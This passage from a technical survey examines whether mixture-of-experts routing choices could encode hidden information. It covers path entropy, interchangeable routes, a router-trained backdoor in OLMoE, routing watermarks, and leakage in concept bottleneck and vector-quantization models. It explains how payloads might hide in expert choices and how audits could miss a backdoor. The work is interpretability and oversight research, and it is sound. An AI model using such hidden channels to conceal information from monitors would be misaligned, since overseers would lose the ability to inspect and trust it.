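Their sample had about 10 million tokens, or roughly 2²³. Even if every token had taken a different path, the sample would have covered only one possible path in 3.5 million. Judging whether the tokens that share a path form a coherent group takes several tokens. If ten are enough, the sample could support labels for at most a million paths.

These numbers leave out most of the trace, because the model runs four experts at each layer and the path records only the top one. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four, so the nine layers allow 35,960⁹ ≈ 2¹³⁶ combinations.

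Most possible paths may never occur. Text is repetitive and the layers depend on each other, so a few hundred thousand paths might cover most tokens. One could check this by counting the tokens whose path occurs only once in the sample. Their share of all sampled tokens is roughly the chance that the next token will take a path not in the sample, by a standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Ye and colleagues do not report this share. Their examples necessarily come from paths that at least a few tokens followed, and it is unknown whether rare paths are equally readable.

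The same shortage makes it hard to measure how much information the paths carry. The direct way is to count how often each path occurs and compute the entropy from the counts. But an estimate from 10 million tokens can't exceed log₂ 10,000,000 ≈ 23 bits, the value it reaches when every path is different. If all paths were equally likely, the estimate would be about 23 bits whether the true entropy was 30 bits or 45.

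Shorter stretches of the path are easier to count reliably. Two layers have 1,024 possible pairs of top experts and three have 32,768 triples, so 10 million tokens are plenty. That may not be enough for four layers, which have about a million combinations, and it is too few for five, which have 34 million. One can estimate the entropy of the whole path by assuming that each layer depends only on the one before it, as *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* does. If the pair counts are reliable, this gives an upper bound, because considering more of the earlier layers cannot increase the uncertainty about the next one. Li, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that layers also depend on earlier ones, so the true entropy is probably lower.

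A reader can describe a path that nobody has seen before by finding what the labels of its nine experts have in common. This needs only 9 × 32 = 288 labels. With current labels, though, the errors compound. If each label has a recall of 0.64 and the misses are independent, all nine labels will match a token that took the path only 0.64⁹ ≈ 1.8% of the time. A method that tolerated a few mismatches would do better.

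Combining labels also cannot reveal a property that none of them mentions. For the French and English commas, the combined labels would still mean only "punctuation".

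## Routes that change while the output stays the same

Expert labels can carry a hidden payload, but a router can use them this way with little or no harm to the model's predictions only if it has interchangeable routes, meaning different selections of experts that produce the same or nearly the same output. Otherwise, each choice made to encode the payload makes the predictions a little worse, and training discourages it. The earlier arithmetic assumed that the twin experts were interchangeable, but in trained models interchangeability varies a great deal from token to token.

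### Why the output does not identify the route

*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and learns from the rewards they earn. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to train the model. Small numerical differences between the programs, and updates to the model in the meantime, can send the same token to different experts. Developers can measure how far the two versions of the model have drifted apart by comparing the probabilities they give each token, but the route can change without changing those probabilities.

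The argument is short. Suppose a layer runs K experts for each token, and two routes have K − 1 of them in common. The first route adds expert e₁ and the second adds expert e₂. Suppose also that the common experts have the same weights on both routes, that e₁ and e₂ have equal weights, and that they compute the same vector for this token:

E₁(x) = E₂(x).

If two experts give the same output for a token and receive the same weight, swapping one for the other doesn't change the layer's output, which is the weighted sum of its experts' outputs. If the rest of the computation is also the same, the model gives every possible next token the same probability, so no test based on those probabilities can reveal which expert ran. The two experts need to agree only on the tokens for which the router swaps them, so a pair that differs on program code could still be interchangeable on commas.

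An exact match also hides the swap from the rest of the model, because the next layer receives the same vector in both cases. Only someone with the trace could then read the payload. For later layers to use it, the two experts' outputs would have to differ enough to affect those layers, but with only a small effect on the final probabilities.

Training would probably make exact twins diverge. As Jin and colleagues point out, only the experts that run on a token get a direct training signal from it. If a router sent French commas to one twin and English commas to the other, the two would train on different text and might stop being identical. The earlier code, in which only a pair of choices reveals the language, would be less prone to this because each expert receives half the commas in each language.

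Measurements suggest that experts in real models are not copies of each other. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, compared how experts in Mistral and Qwen models respond to small changes in their input, and found almost no similarity between experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* found that the experts' subspaces overlap substantially in six architectures. But experts with overlapping subspaces can still respond differently to the same token.

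Experts that differ in general can still be interchangeable on particular tokens. *SRA-MoE* studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision but also sends some tokens to different experts. Many of these shifts barely affected the output, even when the routes changed a lot, but others affected it substantially.

### Running one expert instead of six

DeepSeekMoE selects 6 of 64 experts for each token at each layer, and two shared experts always run as well. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model predicts text with just the highest-weighted of the six, and report that perplexity rose by only about 5% on three kinds of text. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens, so a 5% rise is about 0.07 bits per token.

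If five of the six choices hardly affect the output, they could in principle carry something else. Once the top expert is fixed, the other five can be any of

C(63,5) = 7,028,847

sets, so they could hold at most log₂ 7,028,847 ≈ 22.7 bits per layer. The counting limit for the full selection of six is 26.2 bits.

This bound is generous because the test left out five experts rather than replacing them with five others. A badly matched expert adds its own output to the token's vector, which may do more harm than running no expert. The 5% is also uncertain, since Chaudhari and colleagues plot a normalised logarithm of perplexity. If the logarithm rose by 5%, a model's loss of 3 bits per token would rise by 0.15 bits, about twice the increase from a 5% rise in perplexity itself.

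Their other measurement adds little evidence. They compared the token's vector after adding one expert's output with the vector after adding all six, and found a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) as high as 0.95 in some layers. But both vectors include the same residual stream, which may be much larger than what the experts add. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and two expert outputs of length 1 are at right angles to it and to each other. Adding each output separately to the residual stream gives two vectors with a similarity of 0.99, even though the outputs themselves have a similarity of 0.

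### Trying other routes for the same token

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer mathematics and science questions and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. For one token at one layer, they replaced the experts the model had selected with another set of the same size, recalculated the routing weights and ran the rest of the model as before. They scored each set of experts, or route, by the probability the model then gave to the next token in the correct solution.

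For each token, they tried 32 alternative routes. They made each one by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selecting the top ones again. They called a token confident if the average probability of the right next token under these routes was above 90%, and fragile if it was 50% or less. The results below are for mathematics problems at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts.

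| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| How often the standard route was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the right token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the right token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the choice of route makes almost no difference to the probability of the right token. In gpt-oss-20b, the standard route was the best candidate for only 13.9% of confident tokens, yet it gave the right token a probability of 99.2%, compared with 99.6% for the best route. The best route also beat the standard one by at most 0.4 percentage points at the first and middle layers and in the other three models.

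On fragile tokens, by contrast, the standard route was the best of 33 less often than the 3% expected from picking at random. This does not make the router worse than chance, because the standard route's probabilities stayed close to the average of the alternatives, and a route near the average is rarely the best. Yoon and colleagues also identified the best route with hindsight, using a next token that the router could not have known. Still, a 20-point gap means that routes are far from interchangeable on these tokens, and a code that switched between them would disturb the predictions.

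For a confident token, if all 33 routes are different and harmless, the choice among them can encode log₂ 33 ≈ 5 bits at that layer. The pool of 32 experts allows about 10.5 million selections of eight, or 23.3 bits. Yoon and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, so many of the untested selections would probably be harmless too.

Neither figure is a measured capacity. A code needs all its routes to be harmless, but Yoon and colleagues report the best alternative, not the worst. A single route that gave the right token zero probability would lower the average of the 32 by only about three points, so it could go unnoticed. Yoon and colleagues also changed one layer at a time, and say they don't know whether the effects of changing several layers would add up or cancel. A swap at an earlier layer could also affect later tokens through attention, which the score doesn't measure. A swap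 at the last layer can't do that, but there are no layers after it to read a payload.

### Why training leaves other routes unjudged

Yoon and colleagues trace the poor choices on fragile tokens to the way models learn. A model's loss on a token depends only on the experts that ran. Let C be this loss, h the combined output of the selected experts, and s_j and g_j the score and weight of expert j. If expert j ran, the effect of a small change in its score is

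∂C/∂s_j = g_j ∇C · (E_j(x) − h),

where ∇C gives the direction in which changing h would raise the loss fastest. If moving h towards expert j's output would lower the loss, training raises that expert's score. If expert j did not run, the model never computed E_j(x), and the derivative is zero. Training can therefore adjust the weights within the current selection, but gets no direct information about whether a different selection would have done better.

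The penalty for uneven use doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't measure how well an unused expert would have handled a particular token. But it can lead the model to use neglected experts more often, which gives the router some indirect information about them.

Ordinary training does little to favour one of two equally good routes for a given token. The choice may depend on a quirk of the token's vector that happens to correlate with a property of the text, and this correlation doesn't affect the loss. The trace could therefore carry information about that property by accident. This effect is much weaker than a training pressure that would organise choices across layers into a code.

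A small amount of targeted training can still change the routes. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. When a token's loss was above a threshold, they tried other selections of experts. If the best of these beat the current selection, they trained the router to prefer it. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved slightly more competition problems at most of the attempt limits tested. Yoon and colleagues describe the gains as small and treat them as evidence that better routes were available to the router.

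The retraining also changed the routes of confident tokens. On the same solutions as before, the router's choice was the best candidate for 27.0% of these tokens, down from 42.7%, but the average probability of the right token fell only from 99.5% to 99.4%. The router had apparently changed many of its selections on easy tokens with almost no effect on that probability. On fragile tokens, its choice was the best candidate 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the right token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The set of fragile tokens also changed slightly, so these numbers are weak evidence that the router had become better at handling them.

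### An expert that carried a trigger

Unlike the findings above, *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* provides evidence that a route can cause a specific effect. It studies OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that selects 8 of 64 experts for each token at each of its 16 layers. According to *OLMoE* (2024), the model uses dropless token-choice routing, so tokens do not compete for places with an expert.

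The researchers froze all the experts and trained only the routers on contaminated data, which taught the model to show a target behaviour when the input contained a trigger. The model showed this behaviour on about 99.8% of such inputs and kept its accuracy on clean ones. Because the experts were frozen, the training could produce the behaviour only by changing which experts ran and how much weight each one had.

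To test whether particular experts were responsible for the target behaviour, the researchers blocked the expert at each layer that was used disproportionately on inputs with the trigger. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, the rate of the behaviour fell from about 0.998 to about 0.23. Blocking matched experts with no such link to the trigger had little effect, so the drop was not just the damage that blocking any expert would cause. By blocking experts at single layers and intervening on the experts' outputs, the researchers traced most of the effect to one expert in layer 2.

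A route can therefore carry a signal that the rest of the model acts on, even under token-choice routing. The signal here is one yes-or-no fact, whether the trigger is present, while the model's counting limit is about 513 bits per token. Most of the signal went through one expert, so an observer who knew the trigger could have found it by checking experts one at a time. The expert's label might still not mention the trigger, because labels come from ordinary text, where the trigger would be rare. The remaining 23% may have gone through other experts, but even that would not be evidence of a joint code.

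In a model without contaminated training, the trigger already reached the same expert, but that expert did not drive the behaviour. An auditor who checked only which expert the trigger reached might therefore see no change. Router training can also change the weight given to an expert, which the routing trace does not record.

### Identities written into routes on purpose

Developers who release a model may mark it with a hidden identifier, called a watermark, so they can recognise stolen copies. Two recent methods put the watermark in the expert choices of token-choice models. They are the closest demonstrations so far of a trained code that spans several layers.

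*PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) designates two experts at each of the model's last six layers. If the input starts with a secret trigger, every token after it should go through at least one of the two at each of these layers. One part of the training loss steers triggered inputs towards the designated experts, and another keeps ordinary inputs on their usual routes. To check a suspect model, the owner enters an input that starts with the trigger and looks at which experts the tokens after it went through.

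The designated pairs can also identify the model's owner. A layer with 60 experts has 30 non-overlapping pairs, so one layer can record log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, and six layers can record about 29.4 bits, enough for about 730 million identities. This capacity was calculated, while the main experiments, on four models, tested whether the owner could detect the mark. Detection succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the mark raised perplexity by less than 2%.

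Gao and colleagues also claim that an observer without the trigger would need more than 10,000 routing decisions to notice the watermark with 95% confidence, but their bound does not support this number. With the values they give, the bound allows a relative entropy between marked and unmarked routes of up to 0.04 nats, or about 0.06 bits, per decision. If the decisions are independent, this rules out reliable detection only for up to about 70 decisions. The true difference may be far smaller than the bound, and detection would then need more decisions. The observer would also need to know how the unmarked model routes its tokens, and an owner can keep that model private.

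*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a second method, which trains small additions to the attention blocks and leaves the routers and experts unchanged. The additions alter the vectors that the routers receive. Each customer's copy contains a code with 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, for a maximum of 32 bits. Every position has its own secret trigger and four reserved experts at one layer, one for each symbol. To read a position, the owner enters its trigger and sees which of the four experts runs on the last token of the prompt.

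In tests on five models, with 50 marked copies of each, the owner recovered every symbol. Ordinary prompts seldom use the reserved experts at the position where the owner reads the code. The identity is unrelated to the subjects these experts handle, so their labels would not reveal it. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained 50 copies with PathMark, each with a different identity, and recovered every position in OLMoE. However, PathMark noticeably changed the model, lowering its perplexity from 12.12 to 8.85, perhaps because the method involves further training on text.

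Both methods write a hidden payload in the sense used here, but unlike the parity example, neither needs a combination of choices to keep it hidden. In PathMark, someone with the trigger can read 4.9 bits from each layer separately. Liu and colleagues' method needs a separate prompt for each position, so no single trace contains the whole identity.

The watermarks also don't depend on interchangeable routes. The rerouting in Liu and colleagues' method changes the output enough for the owner to identify at least 98.8% of copies from their output token probabilities alone. The change goes unnoticed because the triggers almost never occur in normal use. Both methods directly reward the model for sending triggered inputs to particular experts, whereas training on text prediction does not.

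*Beyond the Previous Layer* (2026) found dependence between layers in OLMoE and another model, JetMoE, that reached back further than the layer just before. Nobody had planted a code in either model, so dependence between layers is not in itself a sign of such a code.

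## Concept bottleneck models: yes-or-no concepts that still leak

A language model can pass information around its experts through the residual stream, so it has little need to encode it in its expert choices. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, all information about the input is meant to pass through a list of named concepts, such as "has black wings". The model predicts these concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. People choose the concepts in advance and label the training data with them, so each predicted concept can be compared with its true value.

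The concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 has two parts. The concept predictor takes an input, such as an image, and gives each concept a probability, and the label predictor turns those probabilities into an answer. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that mistakes a cat for a Tyrannosaurus because it rated "two-legged" at 0.9. Someone who notices the mistake can set that value to 0, which changes the answer to "cat". This correction, called an intervention, is reliable only if the value carries no information beyond the concept.

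### How probabilities leak

A soft model passes its concept probabilities to the label predictor, while a hard model passes only a 0 or 1 for each concept. Soft models often predict better, partly because the probabilities carry extra information.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values gave no information about parity. Half the digits were odd, so the model should have scored 50%, but with soft concepts it scored 69%. In a very similar test, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*,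 got 67.3% with soft concepts and 50.5% after rounding them to 0 or 1.

Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001 both mean "not a four", but they place the image at different distances from the network's boundary around fours. In the MNIST test, both concept outputs were correlated with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone can predict parity with 86% accuracy.

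Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor on the concepts first and only then trained the label predictor on its output, so nothing in training rewarded the concept predictor for leaking information.

Training both parts together adds a reward. In another of their tests, the data contained three independent facts, each true half the time, and the task was to say whether at least two were true. The model had concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they settle the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third fact, so someone who knows only the two true values can be right at most 75% of the time. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%, which is a slip.)

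AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A network that used the two true values reached an AUC of 0.875, and the jointly trained soft model reached 0.999. The soft model's two values together must therefore reveal the third fact almost perfectly when the answer depends on it. Each value alone predicted the third fact with an AUC of only about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. The comparison is loose because the 0.75 covers all cases, including those where the two facts agree. Still, it suggests that the two named values together carried much more information about an unnamed fact than either did alone.

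### A hundred meaningless questions

Rounding removes the fine differences between probabilities, but many rounded concepts together can still narrow down what an image shows. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, using 500 of each digit for training and 500 for testing. The task was again to classify each digit as odd or even.

They generated each concept at random by drawing a coefficient between 0 and 1 for every pixel. They multiplied each pixel's brightness by its coefficient and added up the results. The concept was true if the sum fell below a random cutoff, so each concept divides the space of possible images in two along a flat plane. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

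| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Groups, at most | Groups if the planes were parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 1,024 | 11 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | about 10¹⁵ | 51 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | about 10³⁰ | 101 |

A similar network that used all 784 pixels directly reached 99%.

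Meaningless concepts help because they divide the images into groups, and the label predictor only has to learn whether each group is mostly odd or mostly even. One concept makes two groups, a second can split each of those in two, and m concepts can make up to 2ᵐ groups.

The actual number of groups was probably far smaller. Because all the coefficients are positive, every sum mostly measures how much ink the image contains, so the concepts are nearly the same test with different cutoffs. If the planes were exactly parallel, m of them would make only m + 1 groups. This would explain why hard accuracy barely rises between 50 and 100 concepts, since measuring the ink more finely soon stops helping. The concepts are also less meaningless than they sound, because a zero usually takes more ink than a one. This explanation is inferred from how Mahinpei and colleagues drew the numbers, and they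 did not test it.

Parity carries one bit of information here. By Fano's inequality, the 100 hard concepts contain at least 0.24 bits about it, and the soft ones at least 0.61. The soft concepts revealed more than the hard ones at every size in this experiment, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones.

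### Three definitions of leakage

Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak at all, largely because they define leakage differently. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct answer, ĉ the soft concepts and c the hard ones. This is the information that the probabilities give about the answer beyond what their rounded versions give. A hard model passes only the rounded versions, so ĉ equals c and the leakage is zero by definition. Lockhart and colleagues likewise regard leakage as purely a result of using soft concepts.

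*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, but its c stands for the true concepts. A hard model can leak under this definition because its rounded predictions can be wrong, and mistakes that depend on the answer give information about it.

Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, write that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. The random-concept experiment is poor support for this claim because its hard values appear to be the true ones, computed directly from the planes, so the leakage would be zero under either version of the formula. The experiment does show that correct yes-or-no values can together give information that no one would expect from each value alone. This result is more relevant to hidden information in expert choices because it doesn't require any mistakes in the values.

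The third definition looks at concepts singly or in pairs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, speaks of task leakage when a predicted concept gives more information about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Interconcept leakage occurs when the prediction for one concept gives more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does. Both measures can miss a code spread over many concepts.

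### A message in the mistakes

The Hamming code, a standard tool for correcting data errors, shows how large such a code could be. Suppose a hard model has three concepts, numbered 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The label predictor reads the message by taking the exclusive-or of the numbers of the concepts marked true. If the first and third are marked true, the result is 01 ⊕ 11 = 10.

To send 01 instead, the concept predictor has to change the result by 10 ⊕ 01 = 11, so it marks concept 11 as false. That leaves only concept 01 marked true, so the result is 01. The predictor can send any of the four possible messages with at most one false statement.

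With 63 concepts, numbered 1 to 63, the same method sends six bits and still gets at most one concept wrong per image, so concept accuracy would stay above 98%. Suppose the true concepts behave like independent coin tosses and the answer is a six-bit number unrelated to them. Then no single concept or pair of concepts reveals anything about the answer, and the measures for task and interconcept leakage are both zero. Makonnen and colleagues' formula, applied to the whole list, gives six bits, while Ragkousis and Parbhoo's gives zero because the model passes only hard values.

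No experiment has shown a concept bottleneck model learning such a code, and the usual way of training hard models doesn't encourage it. Havasi and colleagues describe training each part separately, using the true concepts. The concept predictor isn't rewarded for helping with the answer, and the label predictor never learns to use the concept predictor's mistakes. Separate training may therefore protect a hard model as much as rounding does.

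### Hard models on birds

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right.

| Model | Right species | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained jointly with little weight on concepts | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, with each concept depending on earlier ones | 81.7% | 81.4% |

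The soft model almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly, yet it usually identified the species. When the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, its accuracy fell because the corrections removed the extra information. The same replacement made the hard models more accurate.

The researchers give two reasons why hard models can lag behind soft ones. One is that a standard concept predictor predicts each concept separately, so it may label an animal as having both fur and scales. The model in the last row avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, each based on the earlier ones.

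The other is that the concept list may lack something the task requires. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, 100 of them in the bird test. Identifying one species among 200 takes only 7.6 bits, so this channel could easily hold the whole answer. A user who needs a complete explanation can have the model average over the unnamed values, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that a side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct. It also argues that hard concepts irrelevant to the task can themselves leak.

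### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. Training requires the internal value for "black wings" to predict whether the wings are black, but does not require it to exclude other information. In principle, the value could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

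Their remedy is a penalty on everything in a value beyond its own concept. If Zⱼ is the value, X the input and Cⱼ the true concept, the aim is to minimise

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ).

For a yes-or-no concept, this pulls the value towards +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The method also adds random noise, which masks small deviations from those targets.

To test it, they left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then measured how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts did. The table compares an ordinary soft model with the strictest version of the new one.

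| Images | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, strict | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the two sets of simple images, the penalty removed the leakage but also most of the accuracy, so the ordinary model had relied heavily on information outside its concepts. On the photographs, the penalty removed little of the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult for such varied images.

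The ordinary model also kept information that it had no reward for keeping. On the simple shapes, it removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about their orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

Almudévar and colleagues report that hard models removed the extra information no better than ordinary soft ones, but they measured the internal values before rounding. On the simple objects, these values in Havasi and colleagues' hard model removed 28.2% of the uncertainty, yet the model's task accuracy was only 24.2%, about the same as the strict model's. The network contained the extra information, but little of it seems to have survived rounding in a form the label predictor could use.

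### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list without "scales", for example, makes reptiles hard to identify, and a model limited to such a list will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore favors letting the missing information through while keeping the named concepts correctable.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model without deliberate leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed values that Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage, reached 73.3%. Its training included an extra term that rewarded right answers after all the concepts were set to their true values. The second model predicted the concepts about as well as the first, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939, and correcting its concepts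 improved its answers.

Both label predictors add up weighted values, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare which values mattered most for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their top five values. Two copies of the non-leaky model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky model.

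This is good evidence that a model with leakage can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answers. A top-five list leaves out the rest of the 500 unnamed values, whose combined effect may be large even if each weight is small. The 26-point gain in accuracy had to come from information outside the 22 concepts, and good concept predictions don't show what that information was.

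Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if an explanation has to say why a bird belongs to its species. But the non-leaky model's answer, right or wrong, depends almost entirely on the listed concepts, so someone who wants to rule out hidden information may accept its lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also agrees that leakage can help a model exploit misleading correlations, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

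### From concepts to experts

The same counting applies to routers, since whether an expert ran is also a yes-or-no value. In gpt-oss-20b, each token's trace is a list of 768 such values, one for every expert. They could carry 768 bits if they varied independently, but exactly four experts run in each layer, which lowers the limit to 363 bits.

The geometry is similar too. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the router's rows for two experts, and any constant offsets are left aside, expert i scores higher than expert j when

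(rᵢ − rⱼ) · x > 0.

This is again a plane that divides the possible vectors x into two groups. A layer with 32 experts has 496 such planes, one for each pair of experts. The random-concept experiment therefore suggests that even a router with random weights would reveal something about its tokens.

Expert choices, unlike concepts, have no correct values to train against. Training penalises a concept predictor for every wrong concept, which limits how often it can use wrong values to carry extra information. People label the experts only after training, so a router isn't penalised for departing from the labels and can do so more freely than a concept predictor can depart from its concepts' correct values.

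Without true values, the leakage formula also has no c. The experts that the labels predict for each token could be used instead, and the formula would then measure the information in the routes beyond what the labels account for. But with labels as inaccurate as those Lasy and colleagues tested, much of that information might reflect poor labels, so a high figure would not be evidence of a code.

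A low figure could also be misleading, because later layers can get the same information from the residual stream. Similarly, in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, one of the four kinds of model tested scored almost zero on both task and interconcept leakage. That model predicts the answer from the image itself rather than from its concepts, so no extra information had to pass through the concepts.

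## Vector quantization: coarse codes that add up to fine detail

Like a concept bottleneck model, vector quantization makes a network pass its information through discrete choices, but training, rather than people, determines what each choice means. The network keeps a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces each internal vector with the nearest entry. It then has to pass on only that entry's number, or code.

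In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu built this step into VQ-VAE, a model that compresses and rebuilds images, speech and video. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls it the most popular method for learning discrete representations.

### How a network learns a codebook

An encoder turns the input into vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the entries that replace them. If z is one of the encoder's vectors and e₁, …, e_K are the entries, the code is the number k for which the distance

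‖z − e_k‖

is smallest, and the decoder receives e_k. With entries at (0, 0) and (4, 0), for example, the vectors (1, 1) and (−0.5, 0.3) both become (0, 0), and the decoder can't tell them apart. Soft concepts leaked through small differences of this kind.

The lookup is awkward to train because a small change in z usually leaves the code unchanged. The slope is then zero, and gradient descent can't use it to improve the encoder. VQ-VAE uses straight-through estimation, which ignores the lookup when computing gradients. If moving the decoder's input to the right would reduce the error, training moves the encoder's vector to the right, even though the decoder never received that vector. After enough of these steps, the vector that started at (1, 1) passes the midpoint between the two entries and its code changes. The resulting gradients are biased, but the method works well in practice.

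The entries themselves get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the full loss has three parts:

reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β ‖z − sg[e_k]‖²,

where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The second term pulls the chosen entry towards the vectors that selected it, so it ends up near their average. The third, called the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's vectors close to their entries. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25.

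They also tried a method that starts with a continuous approximation of the lookup and gradually makes it discrete. When they trained a model this way from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the approximation, so no quantization took place.

### One code and the whole grid

In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each image had 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits, or 393,216 bits in total. The encoder reduced it to a grid of 32 × 32 codes from a codebook of 512 entries. Each code takes log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the grid takes

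32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 bits,

about one forty-third of the original. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier.

A single code can sort images into at most 512 groups and makes up about 0.1% of the grid's bits. It represents roughly a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, though the encoder also uses some of the surrounding pixels. Even with a perfect description of every codebook entry, a person couldn't tell from one code whether the photograph showed a fox or a microwave, but might well recognise the fox from the descriptions of all 1,024 codes arranged in their places on the grid.

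A powerful decoder can reconstruct much of an image from only a few codes. Another test used three codes (27 bits) to describe each frame from a simulated 3D environment. The reconstructions kept much of the room's layout and the nearby walls, but the decoder generated new textures.

Some single codes do have a meaning. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model that used 128 possible codes and produced 25 per second, then matched each code to the speech sound (phoneme) it most often accompanied. This matching gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. They add in a footnote that a code's meaning may depend on the codes before it, in which case reading codes in sequence would identify phonemes more accurately, but they did not test this.

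In a related speech model, the decoder also received the speaker's identity separately. Changing the identity changed the voice but kept the words, so the codes apparently didn't carry the voice, probably because the decoder could get that information elsewhere. The evidence is recordings that readers can listen to, not a measurement of what the codes contain.

### Codes that correct earlier codes

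Residual quantization describes one vector with several codes. The first stage picks the nearest entry, the second picks the entry nearest to whatever is left over, and so on. The reconstruction is the sum of the chosen entries. ("Residual" here means the remainder, not the residual stream.)

Take the point (6.8, 3.3) in an 8-by-8 square. The first codebook has the entries (2, 2), (6, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 6). The second has (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1).

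1. The nearest entry in the first codebook is (6, 2), which leaves a remainder of (0.8, 1.3).
2. The entry nearest to that remainder is (1, 1), which brings the sum to (7, 3) and leaves (−0.2, 0.3).

The error falls from about 1.53 to 0.36. Two choices among four entries give 16 possible sums, as many as a single codebook with 16 entries. The second code doesn't specify a location by itself, because (1, 1) only means "up and to the right of the first choice" and could belong to (3, 3), (7, 3), (3, 7) or (7, 7). *Draft-and-Revise* (2022) likewise points out that this coarse-to-fine order makes each code depend on the ones before it.

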